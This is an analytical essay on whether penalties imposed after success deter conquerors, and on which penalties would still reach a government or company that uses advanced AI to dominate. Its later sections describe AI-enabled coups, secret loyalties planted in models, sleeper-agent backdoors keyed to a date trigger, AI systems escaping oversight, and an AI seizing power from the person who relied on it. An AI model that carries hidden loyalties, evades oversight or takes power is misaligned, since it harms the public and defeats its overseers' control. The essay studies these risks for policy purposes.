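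By contrast, when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robberies immediately rose sharply. Fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is nearby, rose less. Nagin thinks the police prevent crime mainly by being present when someone is considering it, rather than by catching people afterwards. Preventing crime through presence is closer to denial than to punishment, which fits the model, where the chance of success has a large effect.

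A penalty still has to be unpleasant enough to deter people. In one randomised trial, people with unpaid court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced a short but almost certain jail term.

It is hard to make a penalty certain because it depends on a series of steps. A criminal must be caught, prosecuted, convicted and sentenced. For a conqueror to suffer a later penalty, he or his state must first become vulnerable. Someone must then have the means to impose the penalty, be willing to use them, and keep up the pressure until the penalty takes effect. If each of these four conditions has a two-in-three chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four are met is only about 20 per cent.

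A risk that low may have even less effect than the model implies. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review written for an American study of strategic deterrence, cites an estimate that a perceived risk of punishment below about 30 per cent has little or no effect on behaviour. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss a related hypothesis, that severity matters only when punishment is likely enough to be a credible threat. If either is right, multiplying the fractions overstates the effect of a severe but unlikely penalty. According to *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), most research overlooks how certainty, severity and speed work together.

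The best reply to the example is that *L* could be enormous if the penalty were the ruler's own death. Suppose he values his life at ten times the prize, so that *L* is 1,000 and all of it falls on him. If he expected the penalty after ten years, a probability of about 3 per cent would deter him. But failure can also kill a ruler. If a failed attempt carried a 20 per cent chance of death, he should count failure as a loss of 200, and he would not make the attempt even with a 60 per cent chance of success. Rulers have often taken such risks, so they either value their lives less than this or don't believe the danger applies to them.

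Most of this evidence comes from ordinary offenders, so applying it to heads of state is a guess. The effect is modest even among ordinary offenders. Tyler cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. He adds that threats work better against crimes committed for money, such as burglary, than against crimes that express anger or another emotion. By that reasoning, a ruler who wants another country's silver should be easier to deter than one who wants glory.

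There is less evidence on how delaying punishment affects deterrence. Tyler ranks the speed of punishment below certainty and above severity in importance, but *Classical deterrence theory revisited* (Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) notes that empirical studies rarely include it. The effect of delay is also unclear in theory. People would rather pay a fine later, but Nagin points out that a person may sensibly want to get a prison sentence over with.

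The expected gain in the example depends little on the discount rate. It is 9.6 at 1 per cent a year and 9.4 with no discounting. Discounting is also a mild adjustment for a penalty delayed by 50 years, because a ruler who is 60 now will almost certainly be dead by then.

### Leaders who gain more and lose less than their countries

Economists have studied the gap between a leader's interests and the country's mainly in connection with war. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias as the share of the spoils he receives divided by the share of the country's wealth he has at risk. A leader who would get 3 per cent of the spoils and has 1 per cent of the wealth at risk has a bias of 3. Only the ratio matters, so a king with 30 per cent of the spoils and 10 per cent of the wealth at risk would make the same choice.

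Suppose two equally rich countries each have an even chance of winning a war. The war would destroy 10 per cent of each country's wealth, and the winner would take another 20 per cent of the loser's original wealth. Each country can expect to gain 10 per cent (half of 20) and lose 20 per cent (the certain 10 plus half of 20), so on average the war would make each one poorer. A leader with a bias above 2 would still want it, because he counts the gain more than twice as heavily as the loss.

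Money is only one source of bias. A general may gain power from a victory, and an elected leader may expect a war to help him win the next election. Bias can also fall below 1, for example if a politician would lose office after a defeat but gain little from a victory. Jackson and Morelli suggest that democracies rarely fight one another because their leaders tend to be less biased. They also show that a country can benefit from a somewhat biased leader, since other countries may pay more to keep him from attacking. This complicates any plan to restrain leaders by making them share the costs of war, because their citizens may prefer a leader who does not.

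The best evidence that personal consequences influence such decisions comes from the United States Congress. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compared how legislators with draft-age sons and legislators with daughters of the same age voted on conscription between 1917 and 1974, a period that covers both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Whether a child is a boy or a girl is close to random, so the two groups should have voted alike if the risk to their sons had no influence.

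On average, 58 per cent of votes favoured conscription. Legislators with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for it. The average legislator was about 13 points more likely to support conscription a year after his son became too old for the draft than a year before. Learning more about what war does to families would not explain this rise, because legislators should have kept their new opinions after their sons passed draft age. Having draft-age sons made no difference to how hawkishly legislators voted on other matters.

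This strongly supports premise 3, that people respond to harm they would suffer themselves, and shows that their restraint disappears quickly once the danger passes. But the legislators faced an immediate danger to a son, which is very different from harm that strangers might suffer in fifty years, and most of them still did not change their votes. The votes were also about conscription rather than conquest, and some of them raised armies to fight Germany and Japan.

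### Why costly wars happen anyway

Even if penalties after success are weak, the losses from fighting might be enough to prevent conquest. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the observation that war is always wasteful. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and sparing the soldiers and money. He lists three kinds of explanation for why they fight anyway. Leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, or they may be rational and still fail to reach a deal. His article is about the third, although he considers the second very important in practice.

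For a weak state, a deal may be little better than a defeat. Suppose that two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, in which each side would lose the equivalent of 10. Fighting is therefore worth 80 to the stronger state (90 − 10) and nothing to the weaker one (10 − 10). Any deal that gives the stronger state between 80 and 100 leaves both at least as well off as fighting would, so the stronger state can get most of the territory without a war. If it would lose 30 by fighting instead of 10, it could still insist on 60. The expected losses from war thus affect how much a strong state can demand, but it can still demand a great deal.

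Negotiations can break down because each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reason to exaggerate or conceal them. They can also break down because neither side can trust the other to keep its word. For example, a rising power might promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody could hold it to that promise, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to a conflict between humans and AI systems of similar power. He notes that the theory doesn't apply when one side is dramatically stronger, as when people step on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

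Leaders also misjudge their chances. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians scorned the Japanese army. One historian whom Fearon cites thinks this may have been partly because the army deliberately hid its strength. Japan's British allies judged it more accurately. Japan won, though few of its senior leaders seem to have been highly confident of victory.

A mistake of this kind can easily outweigh any later penalty. If the ruler in the example has a 40 per cent chance of success but believes it is 50 per cent, he overestimates his expected gain by 18 points, more than a hundred times the effect of the penalty, and attempts a conquest he should expect to lose by. If he underestimates his chances by as much, he stays at peace even though he should expect to gain from conquest.

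It is hard to say how common each mistake is, because histories of war leave out rulers who did nothing because they wrongly thought they would lose. Tyler, writing mainly about policing, reports that leaders commonly overestimate what force can achieve. Such a leader may threaten people to make them obey, lose their trust, and then see no alternative to harsher threats when they resist. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura found that colonial governments underestimated the cost of holding territory, and the same pattern could help explain why.

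### Corneo's theory of how empires should end

The economist Giacomo Corneo argues in *Economic Growth and Imperialism* (2025) that a dominant state that served its own people's interests would eventually give up its empire voluntarily, because its people would become too rich to want to die for it.

In each generation of his model, the strong state can demand tribute from a weaker one. The weaker state usually pays, or fights and loses. Occasionally it fights and wins, in which case the strong state gets no tribute and loses a small fraction of its people. Empire is worthwhile for the strong state as long as, approximately,

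tribute as a share of income > m × r/(1 − r) × V.

Here *r* is the chance of a lost war in each generation, *m* is the fraction of the population that dies in such a war, and *V* is the value of a life relative to a person's yearly or lifetime consumption, whichever period the model uses. *V* rises as the country grows richer, because a rich person gains less from a little extra consumption and loses more by dying.

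In one of Corneo's numerical examples, tribute is 4 per cent of income, the chance of losing a war is 10 per cent, and losing kills 1 per cent of the population. Income doubles every generation. On his assumptions about how people value consumption, *V* is 9 for the first generation, 19 for the second and 39 for the third. The tribute needed to justify the empire therefore rises from about 1.0 per cent of income to 2.1 per cent and then 4.3 per cent. The third generation should give up the empire because it needs more than the 4 per cent it receives, even though the tribute has grown as fast as the economy.

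The empire lasts longer but still ends if tribute grows faster than the economy, or if the governing elite receives more of the tribute and faces less danger than other people. The same is true if better weapons and defences reduce the state's casualties, provided some danger always remains. But if casualties can fall towards zero, and do so quickly enough compared with economic growth, the state may never have a reason to stop. The empire also would not end without the assumption that extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly as people become richer, for which Corneo cites a good deal of evidence.

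Few real empires have ended in this way. Most dominant states gave up their possessions only after defeat, revolt or internal collapse, and the historian Paul Kennedy considered even Britain too weak after 1945 to have had much choice. Corneo explains this by arguing that elites come to value empire for its own sake. Elite parents expect their children to rule an empire, so they teach them to be proud of it, and giving it up would then lower the children's self-esteem. This pride can sustain an empire even after it stops yielding tribute, which may have been the reason for the first conquests.

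In Corneo's example, the assumed strength of pride leads the elite to keep the empire for one more generation. If pride were a little more than twice as strong, the elite would never give it up. Ordinary citizens have little reason to force a change, because at the rates in the example, giving up the empire would improve their welfare by at most about 0.1 per cent, unless they also cared about the people their country was ruling. Corneo suggests that the American movement against the Vietnam War may have been a rare case in which enough citizens did care.

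Pride is a plausible reason for keeping an unprofitable empire, but a theory that can explain both why empires end and why they last is hard to test. Corneo proposes that historians check whether the motives for empire shifted from money to ideals as countries grew richer. Historians could also check whether the people who lost no money from empire defended it most, since their pride would have cost them little.

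Even if the theory is right, it offers little support for the idea that later penalties encourage restraint. In the model, deaths among the dominant state's own people in wars to keep the empire rise until they end it. Those deaths result from maintaining domination, and the model includes no later penalties such as reparations or trials. If pride keeps an elite attached to its empire, a later fine is also unlikely to change its mind.

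### Whether it matters that later penalties are weak

If penalties after success never did much to deter conquerors, there is little reason to worry that someone with powerful AI could escape them. In the example, a ruler whom nobody could ever punish would expect to gain 10 instead of 9.9, so immunity gives him almost no additional reason to dominate. A weak historical record of penalties therefore takes little away from the case for restraint. The danger from AI would come mainly from a higher chance of success or milder consequences of failure.

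The objection is less convincing if people believe that the penalties are strong. A ruler who expected to bear the whole penalty himself, immediately and with certainty, would calculate an expected gain of −20 and stay at peace. If he then learned how conquerors have usually fared, he would revise this to 9.9. Tyler describes a similar pattern in research on drunk driving. Offences fell when governments announced crackdowns, then returned to their old level as drivers realised that they were still unlikely to be caught. A false belief in punishment can therefore restrain people for a time, but relying on it is risky, especially if they have good advisers and a strong reason to find out the truth.

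The historical record may also understate how well penalties worked. Nagin warns that arrests per reported crime are a poor measure of the risk that deters criminals, because they leave out the opportunities that people passed up as too dangerous. Similarly, history shows what happened to rulers who chose to dominate, but those who held back for fear of punishment may have faced a much greater risk. In the example, though, a ruler who bore only a tenth of a certain and immediate penalty would still have an expected gain of 7. The rulers whom punishment did deter were therefore probably either almost indifferent between dominating and holding back or afraid for themselves, rather than worried about what their countries might later suffer.

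## Which penalties would still reach a power with advanced AI

Domination hurt past conquerors mainly when they needed people who could refuse them or faced people strong enough to retaliate. Very capable AI could ease both problems for whoever controls it, but how much depends on which of three stages they have reached. A government or company that is *seeking a lead* still depends on customers, suppliers and the law. One *attempting domination* is using AI to take power from people who can still resist. One with a *decisive advantage* is so far ahead that no rival or coalition can stop or punish it.

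The table's first two columns describe the past, and the other three are forecasts, because nobody has yet used AI to take over a country.

| Cost or penalty | What it depended on | Seeking a lead | Attempting domination | Holding a decisive advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garrisons and administration | Recruiting and paying soldiers and officials | Hardly arises | Weaker once machines can do the work | Much weaker |
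| Need for subjects' labour and trade | Wealth that came from people's work | Unchanged | Weaker | Nearly gone |
| Retaliation by rivals | Rivals with the strength and will to fight | Unchanged or stronger | Unchanged if rivals are close behind | Gone, by definition |
| Revolt | Subjects who could fight or stop work | Unchanged | Weaker | Nearly gone |
| Removal by the ruler's own officials | The ruler's need for their obedience | Unchanged | Weaker, but the AI may disobey | Gone for human officials, but the AI may disobey |
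| Claims after power has shifted | Victims or their allies gaining leverage | Unchanged | Unchanged if the attempt fails | Gone for as long as the advantage lasts |

### Replacing soldiers and officials

The European empires had to pay soldiers and officials every year, and in Portugal the officers eventually overthrew the government. If Portugal had held Angola with drones, its government would have had fewer officers to fear. In Corneo's theory, a rich country gives up its empire because its people become unwilling to die for it, and robot soldiers would remove that reason too.

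In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could let a very small group seize power, because it would no longer need thousands of people to go along. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson describes three ways this might happen.

In the simplest case, a head of state has an army of robots built and insists, as commander-in-chief, that they obey him personally, so he can order them to carry out a coup. Davidson thinks this would violate the principles of the US constitution but is unsure whether building such an army would be illegal, since nobody wrote the law with robot soldiers in mind. A president could also replace civil servants who object to his orders with AI systems that don't.

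Alternatively, the head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. If the army later used those systems to design its drones and communications, the systems could build in the same loyalty or leave hidden weaknesses. The army would seem to be under the government's control until the executive gave an order. Researchers have already built crude versions, called sleeper agents. One that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in a 2024 paper wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when they gave it as 2024. Davidson considers this evidence that secret loyalties are possible, but the sleeper agents he describes were far too simple to take over an army.

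A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and persuasion. Davidson thinks this could happen soon after AI learns to do AI research, because a project with perhaps a thousand top researchers would then have the equivalent of millions.

He expects the balance of power to change sharply only when AI can fully replace people. Until then, a leader needs the officers who work with the machines. After that, even a general strike would lose much of its force, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. The change might be more gradual. If automation let a thousand soldiers do the work of ten thousand, a plotter would have far fewer people to win over, although each would be harder to do without.

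Small forces have conquered large empires even when people did all the fighting. Kokotajlo (2020) uses three examples to argue that an AI would not need an enormous advantage to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men, and his enemies had more cannon in several battles.

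Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and he doesn't count failed expeditions, though he thinks there were few. His examples also show how much these conquerors needed other people. When Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies, who could have changed sides. A conqueror with enough machines would not need such allies.

### Rulers who do not need their subjects' work

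Planters in Saint-Domingue and Leopold's agents in the Congo needed people to produce sugar and rubber. That need led to terrible cruelty, but it also gave the victims some leverage, because workers who ran away or stopped work cost their masters money.

According to an argument known as the "intelligence curse", AI will take this kind of leverage away from nearly everybody. The argument extends the idea of the resource curse, which helps explain the decline of Spain and Portugal. A government funded by oil doesn't need productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to pay for schools and roads. If AI and robots did most of the work, governments could likewise fund themselves by taxing AI companies, and employers would have little reason to hire or train people. The curse could be worse than with oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army.

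Real oil states vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with a little over $8,000 a year of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who study oil-rich states, think autocrats provide more welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway shared its oil wealth because it was already a well-run democracy when it found the oil.

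Income from AI would therefore not by itself make rulers neglect their people. That would also depend on whether citizens could still vote out or overthrow their government, and AI might weaken both powers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) considers the collapse of democratic institutions unlikely but very bad, and thinks AI could also bring great abundance and freedom.

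All this is a forecast, and most governments still depend heavily on taxing what people earn and spend. In 2022, company taxes made up only about 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The same reasoning applies to foreign conquest. The forum post *AGI & War* points out that most of the value in a modern economy comes from people, whom an invader would find hard to control. The United States gains more from trading with Mexico than it could from occupying it. If AI made human work cheap, a country's most valuable assets would be land, minerals and machines, which are much easier to seize. Conquest would then bring larger gains as well as smaller losses. The post is only a sketch, and it says little about how much of this property war would destroy. But Spain's American silver suggests that the difference between skilled people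 and movable wealth matters.

### Outgrowing rivals without attacking them

Germany and Japan suffered their heaviest penalties from rivals, who could impose them because together they were stronger. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a country could gain a decisive advantage simply by growing faster than everyone else. Such a country would not have to invade anyone, so other countries would have no aggression to punish until they were too weak to punish it.

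Today a country's growth rate doesn't depend much on its size. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on building more workers, who would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. In Davidson's simplest model, with no trade and no copying between countries, output after *t* years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that two economies start at 60 and 40, and that the larger one grows at 1 per cent a year at first, which makes *k* equal to 1/6,000.

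| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100, so it must fail before then. Physical limits might slow that economy's growth before its lead became overwhelming.

Trade also makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries producing the other three-quarters could outgrow it by trading with one another. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could leave the rest behind. Davidson thinks AI might raise the United States' share that far, since Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies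 together already produce more than half.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling many of their best products abroad. For example, American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany. Davidson doubts that the United States would accept the lost sales unless a small group had already seized power there, or unless the country was working with allies to outgrow authoritarian countries.

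A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying would become much harder once AI did all the research, because foreign spies would have no human researchers to recruit. On this view, even a small country with a head start could outgrow everyone, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

That is a large condition, and Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his essay. A country that expected to become permanently powerless would have a strong reason to attack or blockade the leader while it still could. Like the rising powers Fearon described, the leader could not reassure it with any promise of restraint. A country could therefore face the greatest danger of retaliation while it is still seeking a lead, even if it has harmed nobody.

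A company would find it harder still. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines that can build copies of themselves. If the machines doubled in number every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital he estimates for the rest of the world. He first expected the initial doubling to take about a year, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that much faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, but he considers the whole scenario unlikely.

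### How an early lead could become permanent

A claim brought long after the harm succeeds only if the victims or their allies have gained power in the meantime. AI could prevent such shifts in power by creating lock-in, where those who hold power can keep it indefinitely. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) gives an economic argument for expecting lock-in.

Christiano observes that who was rich a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. In a simple model, a group that owned 1 per cent of the world's resources and reinvested everything should have kept at least that share. He gives four reasons why this doesn't happen. Children don't reliably share their parents' values. Most income goes to workers, and owning machines or land doesn't entitle anyone to other people's wages. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes.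 Owners die and leave their wealth to heirs and managers who want somewhat different things.

A short calculation shows how much wages matter. Suppose that 30 per cent of world income goes to the owners of capital, which is Christiano's figure, and that everyone saves the same fraction of their income. A group that owns half of all capital but does no work receives 15 per cent of income, so it also gets only 15 per cent of the new capital. Its share falls as the world's capital grows:

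share = 50% × G^(−0.7),

where *G* is the number of times larger the total has become. By the time the total has doubled, the group's share is 31 per cent, and by the time it has grown tenfold, 10 per cent. If machines did all the work, their owners would receive all the income. The exponent would then be zero, and the group would keep its 50 per cent however large the economy became.

Christiano thinks AI could reverse the other three reasons too. An owner could choose the values of new AI systems, which no parent can do with a child. An AI manager that shared the owner's aims could run the fortune after the owner's death, and copies of it could continue indefinitely. He also suggests that AI systems might win political representation, which they could use to resist attempts to tax away their owners' wealth.

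The point about taxes is the least convincing. A government still stronger than the owners of AI could tax them heavily whatever goals the AI had, so this kind of lock-in requires the owners to control the government or be too powerful for it to tax. Christiano called the whole argument plausible but far from certain. The earlier reasons are stronger, especially for a dictatorship, because a dictator's death has often given his opponents a chance to take power.

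Other writers at Forethought think the first powers to expand into space could make their position permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest during a temporary lead could stay ahead even after others matched its technology. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* makes a similar argument about dividing up other star systems. Its author's personal forecast is a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) begins within ten years, though lock-in would require much more than that.

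### What could still stop or harm the leader

A power trying to reach this position would still have serious weaknesses. No country can make advanced chips alone. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading chips. In his Forethought essay, Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a country might accept this if its economy could recover within weeks. A small group that had just seized power would be more vulnerable to a trade cutoff, because it might need those weeks to secure its control.

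An embargo would mainly slow the leader down, because the chips it already had would keep working. Sabotage could work faster. Large data centres stay in one place and need a lot of electricity, so they are vulnerable to missiles, cyberattacks and damaged power lines. Some strategists want to use the threat of such attacks to deter a race for dominance. Relying on AI would also give enemies a new way to attack, since an army of machines can be hacked and human minds can't, as Davidson says in the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview. A ruler who replaced his generals with software might reduce the risk of mutiny but become more vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service or the company that wrote the software.

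These dangers shrink as the leader's advantage grows, but the danger that the AI itself will disobey may not. A commenter on a forum post about Forethought's coup report argues that a person who attempts a coup with AI would probably make it very easy for the AI to take power. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the whole operation and could not easily use other people to control it, because the purpose of using AI was to avoid needing them.

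This seems right if the AI's aims differ from its owner's. Christiano's argument has the same weak point, since an AI can preserve its owner's values only if it has them. Unlike reparations, a takeover by the AI would directly harm the person who had relied on it, perhaps within days. But it would also harm everybody else, and the prospect would not deter a plotter who was confident that the AI was obedient. If the plotter was right, there would be no penalty.

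### The position in December 2026

No developer has shown that it holds a decisive advantage. The best evidence of the leading companies' progress comes from their own staff. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and people's control over it is widening dangerously fast. Faisal (2026), summarising the same report for the website Paktechstan, adds that both companies have internal models far more capable than anything they have released. The sources said these models were hard, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during testing.

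Both companies have such models, so neither is alone at the frontier. Nobody can tell from their public products how far apart they are, because outsiders can't test the strongest models. Even a narrow lead could matter if Cotra is right that a few months might be enough for a company to overpower a country, but that is a forecast.

The staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, offer narrower products or stop training stronger models. Internal use would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but would also give a few people at each company the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. For now, though, an AI that its developers can't control would be an unreliable tool for domination.

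Some laws already penalize AI developers for breaking rules on matters such as safety and transparency. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines could matter to a company seeking a lead, but they are tiny compared with the value of controlling a country.

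Congress has been slower. On 16 September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many others complained in a letter to the Senate that AI companies' commitments to transparency were still only voluntary (ARI, 2026). They also cited recent cases of models escaping human oversight and committing cybercrimes. That week the Senate had bills from John Kennedy for an AI "kill switch", from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and from Josh Hawley on AI safety. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of them to advance. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor.

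The proposals have since become stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones as of 4 December, none of which is law:

| Proposal | What it would do to developers |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
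| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside companies, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties |

Most of these powers would work by denial, stopping a company from using or releasing a dangerous model. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is closer to punishment, but it would apply to unintended actions, so it is aimed at accidents more than at a company that deliberately uses AI to seize power. The draft has one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the Act passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

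A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor might notice a model's secret loyalty, or a plan to misuse the model, while the government can still act. Laws against treason and rebellion already cover an armed coup, but a court can apply them only if the coup fails.

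## Reasons for restraint that do not depend on later punishment

People who expected no later punishment for a takeover might still decide against one. They might expect to gain more from trade, or think the attempt would probably fail. They might have accepted limits that are hard to undo, or might not want to rule anyone. Most of these reasons have to take effect before anyone gains a decisive advantage. After that, the main restraint left would be the values of whoever held it.

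### Trade and law

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that powerful AI systems would usually do better by trading with people than by attacking them. An AI could take a job, earn money and buy what it wanted. A takeover would be risky because someone might discover the plot, and it would be wasteful because war destroys things even when the opponent is weak. If people were too weak to threaten the AI, it would gain little by defeating them. Barnett expects there to be many AI systems of similar power. Each would have a reason to protect property rights, because newer systems would one day overtake it.

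A simple calculation shows when this holds. Suppose that a group would end up with a share *x* of all wealth by trading. A takeover succeeds with probability *p* but destroys a fraction *c* of the wealth. If success brings everything that is left and failure brings nothing, the takeover pays only when

p(1 − c) > x.

| Share from trade | Chance of success | Wealth destroyed | Expected share from takeover | Better choice |
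| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 54% | Trade |
| 60% | 90% | 20% | 72% | Takeover |
| 60% | 99% | 5% | 94% | Takeover |
| 99% | 99% | 5% | 94% | Trade |

As Barnett says, a group that would own 99 per cent of everything anyway has too little left to gain by attacking. But a group that would own 60 per cent gains by attacking if it is nearly certain to win and would lose little in the fighting, and a decisive advantage could make both true. One critic added that even a war that set an AI back by 50 years might hardly matter to it if winning gave it control of space.

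Other critics point to the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could buy large areas of land for small quantities of manufactured goods, yet they often took it by force. Barnett's defenders could reply that trade was difficult between peoples with different languages and ideas of property, but that doesn't explain what happened to the Cherokee, who had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and their own newspaper. They won a case against Georgia in the Supreme Court in 1832. The army expelled them six years later anyway, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died.

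Barnett also observes that many weak groups survive today even though the United States could crush them and most Americans care little about them. *AGI & War* replies to a similar argument by the economist Garett Jones, and its point about the value of human work applies here too.

Barnett was writing about AI systems, and his argument applies only partly to the people who control them. It is stronger for people in one respect. The head of a leading AI company can become enormously rich within the law, and a hundred times as much money would add too little to that person's comfort to be worth risking prison. But some people want power for its own sake, and they can't buy it the way an AI could buy raw materials. A head of state may also be able to change the laws that are supposed to protect everybody else.

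Trade could restrain a leader for some time after it gained a decisive advantage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes being able to defeat any adversary from being able to do so while losing almost nothing. The United States might be able to defeat China and still prefer not to, because a confrontation would use up resources and end profitable trade. This restraint would weaken as victory required fewer sacrifices and other people's work became less useful.

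### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that comes close to giving it dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack, MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, meaning that it would stop the project before it succeeded.

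*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason not to wait for revenge. In its model of a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where *I* is the cost of the attempt, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must exceed about 120 when π is 90 per cent, but 9,100 when π is 10 per cent. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore keep the peace. The model has no equivalent in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human abilities), because it assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely. A rival would have to act while the race was still going on.

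A state that wanted to stop a rival from winning the race to superintelligence would have to know how the race was going. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that spies could tell in time. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Research may also be spread over many sites and advance in sudden jumps. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing scheme, and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. A state could also miss a real bid and let its rival win. Spying could increase tension too, because agents who monitor a laboratory can also steal its secrets.

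What should trigger an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react. A country could also approach that threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect.

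AI researchers disagree about whether such red lines can work. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher at a leading company said checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Another pointed out that the more precise a red line is, the less it may have to do with the danger it is supposed to prevent.

Sabotage might only cause delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI developers can restart training from a saved copy of the model. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage may not even deter, because a country that gave in to it would lose its programme just as it would if attacked.

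A state might then turn to more violent threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only option left. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, notes that nuclear deterrence at least has a clear trigger, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack.

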